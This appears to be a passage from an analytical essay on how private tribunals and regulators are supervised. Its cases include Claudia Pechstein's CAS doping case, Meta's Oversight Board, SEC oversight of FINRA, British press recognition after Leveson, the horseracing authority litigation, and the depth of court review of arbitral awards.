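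The $60,000 comes from a model, and none of these figures can be transferred to sport, where the list is not random and each party appoints an arbitrator. But the study suggests that influence over selection can do harm even when nobody has proved that a particular arbitrator is biased. In its example, the uninformed customer loses even though no arbitrator is corrupt.

### The hearing and the evidence

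The CAS heard Pechstein's appeal over two days in October 2009. Twelve experts gave evidence, and both sides could question them freely. The hearing was private because the rules allowed a public one only if the parties agreed, which gave the federation a veto. Pechstein later complained that the panel had mockingly dismissed her experts' points and would have behaved better in front of an audience.

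All seven judges of the European Court of Human Rights agreed that refusing Pechstein a public hearing violated Article 6. Public hearings protect the parties against secret justice and help maintain confidence in courts. There are exceptions: a person may waive the right, a court may exclude the public to protect children or private life, and a dispute about purely legal or highly technical questions may need no public hearing. The judges held that the last exception did not cover the argument about Pechstein's blood values, because the facts were in dispute and because a doping ban carries a stigma that could damage an athlete's professional reputation. They did apply the exception to the Swiss Federal Court, which had considered only points of law. In 2010 that court had called a public hearing before the CAS "desirable" but held that Pechstein had no right to one.

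She had claimed almost €3.6 million for financial loss but received €8,000 for non-financial harm. The judges saw nothing to suggest that a public hearing would have changed the outcome. Procedural rights are often weak remedies because a court can find that a hearing was unfair and still leave its result in place.

The evidence mattered more because, according to Dispute Resolution Germany, this was apparently the first doping ban based on circumstantial evidence alone. On 23 and 24 November 2009 she asked the CAS to reopen the proceedings, and on 25 November it refused and confirmed the ban. The hospital tests found an inherited blood condition about fifteen years later. They do not prove that the award was wrong, but when a ban rests on contested science, fairness requires a realistic way to reopen the case if the science or the diagnosis changes.

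Federations can also lose cases for lack of evidence. NewsBreak's *CAS defends Russian ice hockey ruling as Putin weighs in* reports a CAS decision in autumn 2026 that the International Ice Hockey Federation had not justified its continued exclusion of Russian teams. The federation cited security, but the panel found its evidence insufficient. The CAS added that it could not order a compromise, such as neutral status, because nobody had requested one. The ruling shows that CAS panels can decide against a powerful federation, even when the decision angers politicians, sponsors and much of the sport. But the winner was another federation, so the case provides little evidence of how an individual athlete would fare.

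### Reasons, costs and publication

Before arbitrators sign an award, the CAS Secretary General may correct its form and point out issues of principle, such as departures from earlier CAS decisions. The Swiss Government told the European Court of Human Rights that this was common in arbitration and that arbitrators remained free to ignore the comments. Pechstein suspected that the Secretary General had influenced her award but could not check, and the judges dismissed the allegation as speculation. A second reader can make decisions more consistent, and showing the comments to both parties would keep that benefit while removing the suspicion.

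Money raises a harder problem. The Olympic movement's contribution to the CAS, which made Pechstein doubt the tribunal's independence, also allowed her to appeal without paying for its services. Appeals against FIFA's disciplinary decisions at the 2026 World Cup were also free, according to Fox Mandal's *CAS releases arbitration rules governing FIFA World Cup 2026 final competition*. Few athletes could afford a tribunal that charged its full cost. Federations should probably pay but have no control over appointments. Even when arbitration is free, an athlete must find her own lawyers and scientists, and quickly. The usual limit for an appeal is 21 days, with ten more for the full written case, according to RBC's *Спортивный арбитражный суд (CAS)*, a Russian guide to the tribunal. O'Leary adds that amateurs and volunteers are often reluctant to go on to the ordinary courts because of the cost.

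Publication helps most when only one party uses the tribunal regularly. Football accounted for 77 per cent of the cases registered at the CAS in 2025, according to FIFA, which issues its own annual report on them. An athlete who has only one case in a lifetime lacks that experience. Malta Sport's *Michael Lenard ICAS President of ICAS pays tribute to former CAS President* reports that the CAS has recently published a list of the arbitrators and clerks appointed in non-confidential appeals since 2022 and improved its public database of decisions. This gives such an athlete a chance to learn the arbitrators' records.

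### Pechstein in the German courts

Pechstein also sued in Munich in December 2012, seeking €4.4 million in damages, according to LawInSport's *A guide to the Higher Regional Court’s decision in the Pechstein case*. In February 2014, the first court found the arbitration clause invalid but ruled against her because it considered itself bound by the award that the clause had produced.

The Munich appeal court sided with Pechstein in January 2015. It said athletes might reasonably accept arbitration in general, but accepted a tribunal in which federations had decisive influence only because they could not otherwise compete. It therefore found that the ISU had abused its dominant position. The CAS replied that the ruling concerned its organisation in 2009 and ignored later reforms, and that Pechstein had never challenged the arbitration clause during the proceedings before it.

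In June 2016 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, reversed the decision. It agreed that the ISU was a monopolist, but regarded the CAS as a genuine arbitral tribunal with sufficient safeguards and held that athletes agreed to the clause freely. Two years later the Strasbourg court reached the opposite conclusion on whether athletes agreed freely.

In the final German ruling, on 3 June 2022, the Federal Constitutional Court unanimously found that the civil judges had violated Pechstein's right of access to justice by overlooking that the CAS's rules gave her no right to a public hearing even where Article 6 required one. The European Court of Human Rights had asked whether her own hearing should have been public. The German court considered that question irrelevant, because the validity of an arbitration clause depends on how the rules are designed. This test is more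 useful, since a court can apply it to a tribunal's rulebook without waiting to see how a hearing turns out. The constitutional judges left open whether the CAS's newer rules were good enough.

The case returned to Munich. According to the ISU, the presiding judge at an October 2024 hearing encouraged the parties to settle. They did so before the court decided on damages, more than twelve years after Pechstein sued.

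### What the tribunal changed

The Court of Arbitration for Sport has reformed itself mainly under pressure from judges. It opened in 1984 with sixty members. The International Olympic Committee (IOC), its president, the federations and the national Olympic committees each appointed a quarter of them, and the IOC paid the running costs. In 1993 the Swiss Federal Court expressed reservations about these ties, and the following year sports bodies created the International Council of Arbitration for Sport to separate the tribunal from the IOC.

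After the Strasbourg judgment, the CAS gave athletes the right to request a public hearing in disciplinary and ethics cases without the other side's consent. The Council of Europe's *Switzerland public hearings allowed in disciplinary proceedings before the Court of Arbitration* records a public hearing under the new rules on 14 November 2019. The Committee of Ministers, which supervises how states carry out Strasbourg judgments, was satisfied that Switzerland had done enough and closed the case in *Resolution CM/ResDH(2020)91* (2020).

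Appointments have changed less. In 2012 ICAS stopped dividing its list of arbitrators into fifths. The dissenting judges objected that this also removed the share reserved for arbitrators who would safeguard athletes' interests. By 2017 athletes' commissions could propose names alongside the sports bodies, but ICAS still chose. Conventus Law reports that the amendments of November 2022 enlarged ICAS to 22 members to represent football better, and created a legal aid fund for football disputes. Bärtsch and Vedovatti (2022) also mention that the number of arbitrators on the general list doubled, which offers more choice but doesn't change who draws up the list. The sports bodies also still appoint members of ICAS. *Ms Dyala Jiménez Figueres Costa Rica joins the International Council of Arbitration*, an announcement about the 2023–2026 term, describes the IOC filling a vacancy in "its quota".

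The difference probably arose because the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the closed hearing but let the list of arbitrators stand, and because federations give up much less by allowing public hearings than they would by losing influence over appointments.

### Tribunals that must meet a public standard

Legislators can set standards for tribunals before anyone sues, and have a public authority check that tribunals meet them. O'Leary points out that Britain has no statute on the form of sports tribunals, and that its governance codes for sport set no minimum standards for them either. New Zealand, Canada and Australia have put national sports tribunals on a statutory footing.

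The European Union's 2013 directive on alternative dispute resolution sets general criteria for private bodies that handle consumer disputes. A national authority lists the bodies that qualify and removes those that no longer do. The people who decide cases must serve long enough to act independently, cannot be dismissed without good cause, and cannot be paid according to the outcome. If a single trader pays them, a panel with equal numbers of consumer and trader representatives must appoint them. The CAS would have had difficulty meeting a similar rule in 2009. The service must be free or cost the consumer only a nominal fee, and it must normally produce a result within 90 days of receiving the complete file. Most importantly, an agreement made before the dispute cannot take away the consumer's right to go to court.

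This deals with compulsory arbitration by letting the weaker party leave. Its weakness is that in many sectors the trader may refuse to take part. The revision agreed in 2025 requires traders to reply when a dispute body contacts them, but does not generally require them to participate.

Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies a similar model to online platforms. A user whose post a platform has removed, or whose complaint it has rejected, can take the dispute to any suitable body that a national regulator has certified. To be certified, a body must show expertise, fair procedures and independence from platforms and users, including financial independence. Certificates last up to five years, and the regulator can revoke them. The platform pays the body's fees if the user wins, and a user who loses does not normally have to reimburse the platform.

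According to the European Commission, certified bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. They overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed. That rate is a poor measure of the platforms' general accuracy, since users pursue the decisions they think are wrong. It may also reflect an incentive that mirrors the one in securities arbitration. The user picks the body, so one that depends on fees could attract more cases by being generous to users. Regulators would need to compare reversal rates between bodies to find out. The decisions do not bind the platform, and a reversal does not necessarily mean that the post went back up. Users can still go to court at any point.

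### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had already built its own tribunal, the Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020. Meta chose the first co-chairs, helped them select the other early members, and put an initial $130 million into a trust that funds the Board. The trust partly separates the Board's funding from the company, and the trustees may not remove a member because of how that member decided a case. These are better protections than CAS arbitrators had in 2009.

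Meta has also promised to carry out the Board's decisions on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, which is more than Article 21 requires. The Board has used that authority against the company. In 2021 it upheld the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts but objected that Meta's published rules did not provide for an indefinite suspension. Meta then changed the suspension to two years. But the Board decides only a few dozen of the hundreds of thousands of appeals it receives each year.

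The Oversight Board's policy recommendations are advisory, and Meta can rewrite the rules that the Board applies. In January 2025 Meta announced the end of its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful conduct. In April the Board criticised Meta for making those changes hastily. No public authority sets the Board's standards or can withdraw its status, and its long-term funding depends on whether Meta chooses to renew it.

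The Board's trust also provided start-up money for the Appeals Centre Europe, a separate body in Dublin that hears disputes about several platforms. The Irish media regulator certified the centre under Article 21 in 2024. Meta endowed the trust, but the centre must satisfy the regulator that it is independent, and can lose its certificate if it stops being so.

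## How the state recognises and supervises a private regulator

The third part of the test is a public standard with supervision. The Irish media regulator's certificate for the Appeals Centre Europe is a small example, and governments use the same procedure for whole private regulators. The state publishes criteria, and a public authority recognises a private body that applies and meets them. The authority then approves or amends the body's rules, reviews its penalties, and withdraws recognition if the body no longer meets the criteria.

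Few real schemes include every step. A scheme also needs a way to bring people and firms under the recognised body's authority. American statutes require stockbrokers and racehorse trainers to accept that authority in order to work in their industries. Britain let newspapers choose whether to join, and most of the large ones stayed out.

### The SEC and FINRA

FINRA writes and enforces the rules for American brokerage firms, and it also runs arbitration for their customers. A firm that deals with the public generally has to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees FINRA. The SEC had no power to review what the New York Stock Exchange did to Harold Silver in 1959, but Congress gave it the power to review such actions in 1975.

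Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan's horseracing ruling, *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026), lists the SEC's powers over FINRA for comparison. The SEC can cancel, add to or delete from FINRA's rules. It can investigate firms itself, demand their documents and enforce rules that FINRA has neglected. It can also remove a FINRA director for cause, take away FINRA's power to enforce its rules, or end FINRA's recognition.

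Ending recognition would be very hard, because the SEC would suddenly have to inspect more than 3,000 firms itself or find another body to do it. FINRA's managers know this, so the SEC's smaller powers probably matter more from day to day. The SEC can remove one director or take over one neglected case with little difficulty, so its threat to do so is believable.

The SEC's power to review penalties was at issue in a lawsuit by Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm. National Law Review's *Alpine v. FINRA Big News* (2024) reports that FINRA sanctioned Alpine in 2022 for breaking FINRA's rules. FINRA's enforcement staff later began an expedited proceeding to expel the firm immediately, and Alpine asked a federal court to stop it. According to Securities Lawyer 101's *Court of Appeals Partially Rules in Favor of Alpine Securities* (2024), the trial court refused, partly because the SEC could review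 every decision FINRA made.

In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the SEC's review was not enough for an expulsion because it would come after the penalty had taken effect. FINRA can repay a fine, but an expelled firm has to close its securities business, and a later win before the SEC would not undo the closure, as the Yale Journal on Regulation explains. The judges therefore barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had run out, but they let FINRA's own proceeding continue.

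The ruling is a narrow, preliminary order, decided by two judges to one, and Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA’s Constitutionality* (2024) points out that it leaves Alpine's larger constitutional challenges undecided. But the principle is useful well beyond finance, because a supervisor's review is worth much less when it comes after the damage. Silver's firm had stopped operating long before the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with him. Claudia Pechstein missed the 2010 Winter Olympics while her ban ran, and no later judgment could have restored her chance to compete there.

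Waiting for the review can also do harm, because a firm that is cheating its customers can continue in the meantime. It is best for the supervisor to decide quickly, or to seek an emergency court order itself, as the SEC can. Letting a private body impose an irreversible penalty alone would save time, but it would omit the public decision that was supposed to justify the body's power.

### Press regulation after Leveson

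Britain tried to supervise private regulators without giving any of them compulsory powers. In 2011 the public learned that journalists at the *News of the World*, a Sunday newspaper, had intercepted a murdered schoolgirl's voicemail. The government set up an inquiry into the press under a senior judge, Sir Brian Leveson. In 2012 he recommended that newspapers continue to regulate themselves, but through a body whose independence and effectiveness someone else had checked.

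The criteria for recognition are in a Royal Charter, a formal document that the monarch grants on ministers' advice. The charter also created the Press Recognition Panel, which assesses regulators that ask for recognition. The panel has no power over newspapers and does not hear complaints about them. Its *Call for information on the effectiveness and future direction of press regulation* (2025) summarises the criteria as independence, secure funding, robust standards, an impartial complaints process and low-cost arbitration. Arbitration matters because few people can afford to sue a newspaper for libel, and few small newspapers can afford to defend a claim.

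The Press Recognition Panel recognised Impress in 2016 and reassesses it periodically. Impress is still the only regulator to have gained that status. The Panel's *Third Cyclical Review Confirms Impress Continues to Meet Charter Criteria* (2025) describes how the Panel checked Impress against 29 criteria, using evidence from Impress, public information, a sample of Impress's case files and responses from the public.

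The procedure worked, but it covered very little of the press. The largest newspaper groups had backed a different regulator, the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which has never applied for recognition. A few years ago, according to Legal Futures' *Press panel pleads with government to introduce legal costs incentive*, Impress had 109 publishers with 193 titles, none of them a major publication. IPSO had 93 publishers with more than 2,600 titles, and several thousand other publishers belonged to neither.

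Parliament had foreseen that publishers might stay out. Section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013 would have changed who paid legal costs when someone sued a publisher over a story. In England the loser normally pays most of the winner's legal costs. Under section 40, a publisher that had refused to join a recognised regulator would normally have paid both sides' costs even if it won, while one that had joined would normally not have had to pay the claimant's costs even if it lost. Courts could have departed from either rule if arbitration could not have settled the dispute or the result would have been unjust.

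Suppose a businessman sues a newspaper over a true story and loses, after each side has spent £200,000. He would ordinarily have to pay most of the combined £400,000. Under section 40, a newspaper outside the scheme could have had to pay all of it, despite winning. If the newspaper had belonged to Impress and the businessman had ignored its arbitration scheme, he would have had to pay his own £200,000 even if he won in court.

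Ministers never brought section 40 into force. In its first annual report, the Panel called for urgent action and said that it could not judge the system's success until section 40 applied, according to Inforrm's *Press Recognition Panel Report* (2016). It defined success as all or most publishers belonging to a recognised regulator. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025) reports that Parliament repealed section 40 in 2024 and that the Labour government had no plans to bring it back.

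Without section 40, recognition offered a publisher almost nothing in return for stricter oversight and an arbitration scheme that claimants could use against it. A newspaper could already say it was regulated if it joined IPSO. The Press Recognition Panel's *PRP Annual Recognition Report February 2025* (2025) says that many publishers prefer IPSO's "more forgiving" regime. Voluntary recognition on these terms tends to attract the publishers with least to fear from it, while those whose conduct prompted the inquiry stay away. Britain never tried recognition with a real incentive, so its experience does not show that such a scheme would fail.

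### The publishers' objection

Publishers had a principled reason to refuse as well as a selfish one. If politicians write the criteria for an acceptable press regulator, they gain some influence over the newspapers that investigate them, and a later government might use that influence less scrupulously. Parliament can amend the charter by a two-thirds vote in each House. That is a high threshold, but a determined majority could reach it when the public is angry at the press.

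The objection becomes much stronger when refusal carries a penalty. In its 2024 annual report, IPSO welcomed the repeal of section 40 because the provision could have forced publishers to pay large legal costs for declining to join a charter-backed regulator. A small local paper facing the £400,000 bill in the example might drop a true story about a rich and litigious person. The public would lose the story even though the paper had done nothing wrong by staying outside a scheme that the government called voluntary.

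Defenders of recognition can reply that the state keeps some distance from what newspapers print. The Panel does not judge articles, and no minister, MP or editor may sit on its board. Recognition also offered independent journalists some protection from the same rich claimants, because a member of Impress could have insisted on cheap arbitration.

The press-freedom argument is convincing against making a truthful publisher pay the costs of someone who wrongly sued it. It is less convincing against recognition itself, because a regulator that fails or refuses the Panel's assessment is free to carry on as before. Parliament could have kept the protection for publishers that joined and dropped the penalty for those that did not. Claimants who turned down a cheap hearing would then have borne the cost. That protection probably would not have attracted the large newspaper groups, because they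 can afford to defend themselves in court.

The objection also gives no reason why IPSO could not meet the criteria without applying for recognition. The Panel says IPSO falls short on independence, impartiality and effectiveness. The Panel is not neutral, since its usefulness depends on regulators applying to it, but its criteria are public and IPSO could respond to each one.

### A private regulator for American horseracing

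In horseracing, Congress took the opposite approach and gave a private body power over everyone in the sport. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 recognised a private nonprofit corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, as the national regulator of doping and racetrack safety. Four members of its board come from the industry and five from outside. Owners, trainers and jockeys must register with it and obey its rules. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a federal agency that mainly deals with competition and consumer protection, supervises the Authority.

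American courts test such arrangements under the private nondelegation doctrine. The U.S. Constitution gives legislative power to Congress and executive power to the president, so the federal government may not hand either to a private body. It may accept a private body's help only if that body works under a public agency with what the Supreme Court called "authority and surveillance" over it. In 1940, the Court upheld a law under which coal producers proposed minimum prices, because a federal commission set the final prices.

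In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that the original Act failed this test because the FTC had to defer to the Authority it was supposed to supervise. The Authority submitted its rules to the FTC, which published them for comment and had to approve them if they were consistent with the Act, even if it thought them unwise. When people objected to the Authority's rules on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's views.

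Congress responded within weeks by copying a provision from securities law. The FTC may now "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules, including for policy reasons. Every appeals court that has considered the amended provision has accepted that it puts the FTC in charge of the rules. The Authority still has considerable influence because it writes the first draft.

The libertarian Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* is more critical. It notes that the Authority's rules bind people until the FTC chooses to act, and argues that directors with so much federal power are federal officers, whom the president, a court or the head of a department should have appointed. The Fifth Circuit rejected that claim because the Authority is a private body. Cato replies that a government should not be able to escape constitutional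 limits by giving its power to a private corporation. This is a fair challenge to any scheme that lets a regulator fine people but exempts it from the rules on public office because it is private.

### Who enforces the racing rules

The Fifth Circuit struck down the Act's enforcement provisions in 2024, but the Sixth and Eighth Circuits upheld them. On 30 June 2025 the U.S. Supreme Court set aside all three judgments without resolving the disagreement. It told the courts to reconsider in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, which it had decided three days earlier.

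In *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court allowed a private company to help the Federal Communications Commission run a telephone subsidy fund. The company calculated figures that the agency used to set charges. The company made no policy, the agency approved its budget and appointed its board, and no figure took effect without the agency's approval. Horseracing's private regulator does plainly different work, such as searching barns and banning trainers, so the case did not settle whether its powers are lawful.

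The Sixth Circuit upheld the Act again in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025) reports that the judges were unanimous and regarded the Authority as subordinate because the FTC has the final say on rules and enforcement. Anyone the Authority punishes can ask an FTC judge, and then the commissioners, to consider the case afresh.

Duncan, writing for the Fifth Circuit in June 2026, reached the opposite conclusion. Before the FTC sees a case, the Authority or its contractor can investigate someone, search their premises, charge them, find them guilty and fine them. One veterinarian left two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer. The Authority accepted that he had bought it long before the ban, forgotten about it and not tried to use it on a horse. It still fined him $5,000 and banned him for 14 months. An FTC judge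 upheld the penalty, and the commissioners declined to hear a further appeal.

Penalties take effect at once unless the FTC or its judge suspends them, so a ban can expire before an appeal ends. Many cases end before the appeal is decided. Duncan describes a woman who received a $55,000 fine and a four-year ban after investigators searched her barn and her mother's car. She settled with the Authority during her appeal, so the FTC's judge never ruled. People often settle because they cannot afford to fight, so the Authority has the most control over those least able to challenge it.

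The federal government's lawyers, Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026), answer these points in *Brief for the Federal Respondents*, filed with the Supreme Court. They imagine that the Authority accuses a jockey of using his riding crop too often. They argue that the Authority has in effect only made a recommendation, because an FTC judge can watch the same video of the race and decide for herself. One lawful use of this kind, they argue, is enough to defeat a challenge to the whole statute. They add that the Authority has never issued a subpoena or sought an injunction. In December 2025 the FTC approved a rule requiring the Authority to get FTC approval before doing either. The brief mentions no similar requirement for searches or charges.

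The Fifth Circuit thinks such rules do not solve the problem, because Congress gave those powers to the Authority and an agency cannot rewrite a statute. The Sixth Circuit thinks the FTC can use its power over the rules to control every aspect of enforcement. The constitutional dispute is close and depends partly on how much an American court should assume in a statute's favour. Whichever court is right about that, the Fifth Circuit has identified real gaps in supervision. The FTC could narrow one by routinely suspending long bans during an appeal, which would bring horseracing closer to what the D.C. Circuit required for Alpine.

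The FTC also has no power to replace the Authority. The Act recognises one named corporation, and only the Authority's own board can remove its directors. If the Authority became corrupt or incompetent, the FTC could rewrite its rules and reverse its penalties one at a time, but only Congress could give the job to another body. The SEC, by contrast, can threaten to end FINRA's recognition, though that power may be hard to use.

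In August 2026 the Authority and the federal government each asked the Supreme Court to review the Fifth Circuit's ruling. Both petitions were pending when the government filed its brief later that month. Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update* reported that the Eighth Circuit had not ruled again by June. The Authority continued to regulate most American thoroughbred racing. Texas remained outside its system, so Texas tracks could not send race broadcasts to other states for betting.

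### What the supervisor can find out

A supervisor that relies on appeals to find mistakes will hear much about excessive penalties and little about lax ones. A trainer who thinks a ban is too harsh will complain to the FTC, but a trainer whom the Authority has wrongly cleared will not, and neither will a newspaper whose regulator has excused it. The supervisor therefore also needs some way to examine the cases in which the private regulator did nothing.

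In the 1990s, FINRA's predecessor, the dealers' association whose many inspections had impressed John Braithwaite, was responsible for policing dealers on the Nasdaq stock market. It had inspected its members for decades, but the warning came from two outside economists with access to the price data. William Christie and Paul Schultz reported in 1994 that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at customers' expense. The SEC investigated and in 1996 censured the association for failing to enforce its own rules.

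The Press Recognition Panel has much less information when it examines IPSO, which is outside its scheme, and relies largely on what IPSO publishes. IPSO reported that it had investigated more complaints in 2025, but the Panel's *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO’s complaints process* (2026) found that the total included 191 complaints in a category that earlier totals had left out. The reported total of 555 suggested a rise of about half, but without those 191 complaints it was 364, the same as in 2023.

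The Panel also calculates that IPSO upheld or settled fewer than 4 per cent of the complaints it recorded in 2025. That figure alone is little help in judging whether IPSO is too lenient, because a regulator can receive any number of hopeless or duplicate complaints. Someone would have to read a sample of the rejected complaints to find out. The Panel can do this at Impress, which submits its files for review, but not at IPSO.

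A supervisor needs the right to inspect the private regulator's files, including those on dropped cases, and to collect some evidence itself. The SEC can do both through its power to investigate firms directly. The FTC can take new evidence in an appeal, but under the Act the Authority decides whom to investigate.

### When the supervisor is captured

A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control, and this can happen to a public supervisor too. Its staff may hope for jobs in the industry, and they often depend on the private regulator for technical knowledge. An FTC lawyer assessing a rule on horse medication will probably find it easiest to trust the Authority's vets. A supervisor that has approved a rule also has a reason to overlook the rule's faults. The SEC approved FINRA's arbitration rules, but economists later found that the arbitration favoured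 firms.

If an industry captures its supervisor, a recognition scheme can be worse than having no supervisor. People may be wary of an industry's private rulebook, but they are likely to be less wary once a public authority has approved it. If the authority approves whatever it receives, it gives the private rules undeserved legitimacy and makes it harder for critics to be heard.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's reply, in *Responsive Regulation*, was to give a public interest group, such as a consumer or environmental organisation, the same information as the regulator, a place in its negotiations with industry, and the same right to sue when someone breaks the rules. An industry that wanted lenient treatment would then have to win over the group as well as the officials. Other groups could compete for the role, so a group that grew too friendly with the industry might lose it. In horseracing,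 this would let an animal welfare group see why the Authority had closed a doping case and challenge the decision before the FTC.

The proposal works best where an organised group already exists and can pay experts. It may also slow decisions down, and the group might pursue its own causes at the expense of the wider public. But it addresses the conditions in which capture is easiest, when only the industry and its supervisor know what is going on. Fixed-term recognition helps for the same reason. If a body must reapply every few years, with the public invited to give evidence, it has to defend its record publicly, and the supervisor has to defend its decision to renew.

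Politicians can capture a supervisor too, which British publishers feared. Keeping ministers away from appointments reduces that risk, but it can leave the supervisor with few allies when it needs new powers. The Press Recognition Panel spent years asking successive governments to bring section 40 into force, but Parliament repealed it.

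## How far courts review private decisions

The Press Recognition Panel can reassess a regulator every few years whether or not anyone complains. A court has to wait until someone sues, and then it decides only that case. But it can give the claimant a remedy without the industry's cooperation.

Claudia Pechstein did reach a court in 2010, but most of her argument about her blood values was beyond its reach because it could not reopen the facts. The depth of court review therefore matters as much as its existence. Four depths are common:

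| Depth of review | What the court may ask | What the court must accept | What follows if the challenge succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural review | Did a properly appointed tribunal stay within its powers and hear both sides? | The tribunal's findings of fact and its reading of the law, even if wrong | The court sets the award aside, and a tribunal may hear the case again |
| Public policy review | Does the result conflict with the legal order's fundamental rules? | The facts, and ordinary mistakes of law | The court annuls the award or refuses to enforce it |
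| Proportionality review | Does the rule or penalty serve a proper aim without going further than it needs to? | A range of reasonable choices, and usually the facts | The court refuses to apply the rule or sends the decision back |
| Full rehearing | Who is right? | Nothing | The court's judgment replaces the private decision |

The categories overlap. A court that reviews awards only for breaches of public policy may still have to consider whether a penalty was proportionate, if a grossly excessive penalty would breach a fundamental rule.

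### Errors that a court must leave alone

Court review in the United States is among the more limited. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, a court may set an award aside for fraud or corruption, for an arbitrator's evident partiality, for misconduct such as refusing to hear important evidence, or because the arbitrators exceeded their powers. It may also correct slips such as a miscalculated sum. The Act does not list mistakes of law among these grounds.

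Mattel, the toy company, and its landlord, Hall Street, tried to add grounds for overturning an arbitration award by agreement. They disagreed over who should pay to clean up contaminated water at a factory site in Oregon, and agreed to arbitrate on condition that the trial court would overturn the award if the arbitrator got the law wrong. The arbitrator ruled for Mattel, but the trial court found a legal error and set the award aside. In *Hall Street Associates, L.L.C. v. Mattel, Inc* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the statutory grounds "are exclusive", so the parties could not add to them by contract. The justices feared that arbitration would otherwise become just the first stage of litigation. According to WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Rejects Expanded Judicial Review of Arbitral Awards*, they divided six to three and did not decide whether an arbitrator's "manifest disregard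 of the law" is a further ground. In a 2013 case, they held unanimously that a court must accept even a seriously mistaken reading of a contract, as long as the arbitrator was really trying to interpret it.

Narrow review suits two companies that chose arbitration freely, although it is odd that these two could not agree to slightly broader review. It suits a brokerage customer much less. If her award is a quarter smaller because the firm knew the arbitrators' records and she did not, she has no ground for a challenge as long as no arbitrator was evidently partial and everyone followed the procedure.

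### Matuzalem and Swiss public policy

A party to an international arbitration in Switzerland can challenge the award on five grounds. Four concern the tribunal's appointment, its jurisdiction, the scope of its decision, and the parties' equality and right to be heard. The fifth is public policy, procedural or substantive. Wolters Kluwer's *Swiss Federal Supreme Court sets aside CAS award* describes a case that Atlético Madrid won on procedural public policy because the CAS had disregarded an earlier court judgment annulling a FIFA decision in the same dispute.

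Substantive public policy is much harder to invoke. An award violates it only if the outcome, not just the reasoning, disregards essential and widely recognised values that should underlie any legal order. A serious breach of "personality rights" can meet that standard. For a professional athlete, these rights include health, reputation and the ability to earn a living from sport.

Francelino da Silva Matuzalem, a Brazilian footballer, broke his contract with the Ukrainian club Shakhtar Donetsk in 2007 and joined Real Zaragoza in Spain. The CAS ordered him and his new club to pay Shakhtar more than €11 million plus interest, as Wolters Kluwer's *CAS Decision sanctioning a ban by FIFA of a football player* recounts. When neither paid, FIFA set a final deadline, after which Shakhtar could have Matuzalem banned from all football activity until he paid. The CAS upheld FIFA's decision in 2011.

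In *Francelino da Silva Matuzalem v. Fédération Internationale de Football Association* (2012), the Swiss Federal Court annulled the award because it seriously infringed Matuzalem's personal rights. The ban would have taken away the income he might have used to pay the debt. It was also unnecessary, because Shakhtar could enforce its claim in the ordinary courts. Lenz & Staehelin's *CAS award set aside for breach of substantive public policy* (2012) notes that this was the first award set aside on this ground since the Swiss arbitration statute took effect in 1989.

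The judges in effect asked whether the sanction was proportionate, so public policy review can protect an athlete in an extreme case. But after one successful challenge in 23 years, the CAS had little reason to expect a court to correct a penalty that was excessive but not extreme.

### Which private bodies English courts will review

English judges have argued more about whether public law applies to a private regulator at all than about how closely courts should review its decisions. If public law applies, a court can ask whether the regulator acted lawfully, rationally and fairly.

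The Takeover Panel supervised bids for public companies in London. In the 1980s it had no statutory powers and no contract with bidders, but the Stock Exchange and government departments acted on its findings. Datafin, a company bidding for a printing group, complained that a rival bidder had broken the Panel's code by acting in concert with another investor. The Panel rejected the complaint. In *Datafin* (1987), the Court of Appeal held that judges could review the Panel because it performed a public function on which the government relied. The court considered the nature of the Panel's power as well as its source. Datafin still lost, because the judges found nothing wrong with the decision. They also said that a court should normally let a takeover run its course, then correct the Panel's approach for future cases.

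The *Aga Khan* case (1993) concerned a filly that won the Oaks, a leading English race, and then tested positive for a banned substance. The Jockey Club, which then regulated British racing, disqualified her. The Court of Appeal refused her owner, the Aga Khan, judicial review because the Club was not part of any system of government control and its power over him came from his agreement to its rules. He could sue on that contract instead. The judges did accept that the Club had great power and that the government might have had to create a regulator if the Club had not existed.

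This reasoning gives weight to consent, although nobody could race seriously in Britain without accepting the Club's rules. The European Court of Human Rights later refused to treat that kind of consent as free in Pechstein's case. In practice, the contract has proved a better remedy than it sounds. When the Jockey Club banned the former jockey Graham Bradley for five years for passing information to a gambler, the courts examined whether the ban was proportionate, much as they would have for a public body. They left the Club a margin of judgment and upheld the ban. Outsiders such as Datafin face a greater risk because they have no contract to sue on. In *Aga Khan* the judges left open whether such people could seek judicial review of the Club.

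### Starting again in the domain-name system

Courts review private decisions most deeply in disputes over internet addresses, where the private tribunal is among the quickest. Anyone who registers an address ending in .com must accept a dispute policy adopted in 1999 by ICANN, the nonprofit corporation that coordinates domain names. A trade mark owner can use the policy to claim an address from its registrant. The owner must prove that the address is identical or confusingly similar to the mark, that the registrant has no legitimate interest in the address, and that the registrant registered and used it in bad faith. A panel of one or three people decides, almost always on written submissions, and can only cancel the registration, transfer it or leave it in place.

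If the panel orders a transfer, the company that manages the registration waits ten business days before acting. If the registrant shows within that time that she has sued the trade mark owner, she keeps the address until the lawsuit ends. The owner must agree in its original complaint to accept the jurisdiction of a court where either the registrant or the registration company is based. The registrant had no choice about the policy, but she can often sue close to home.

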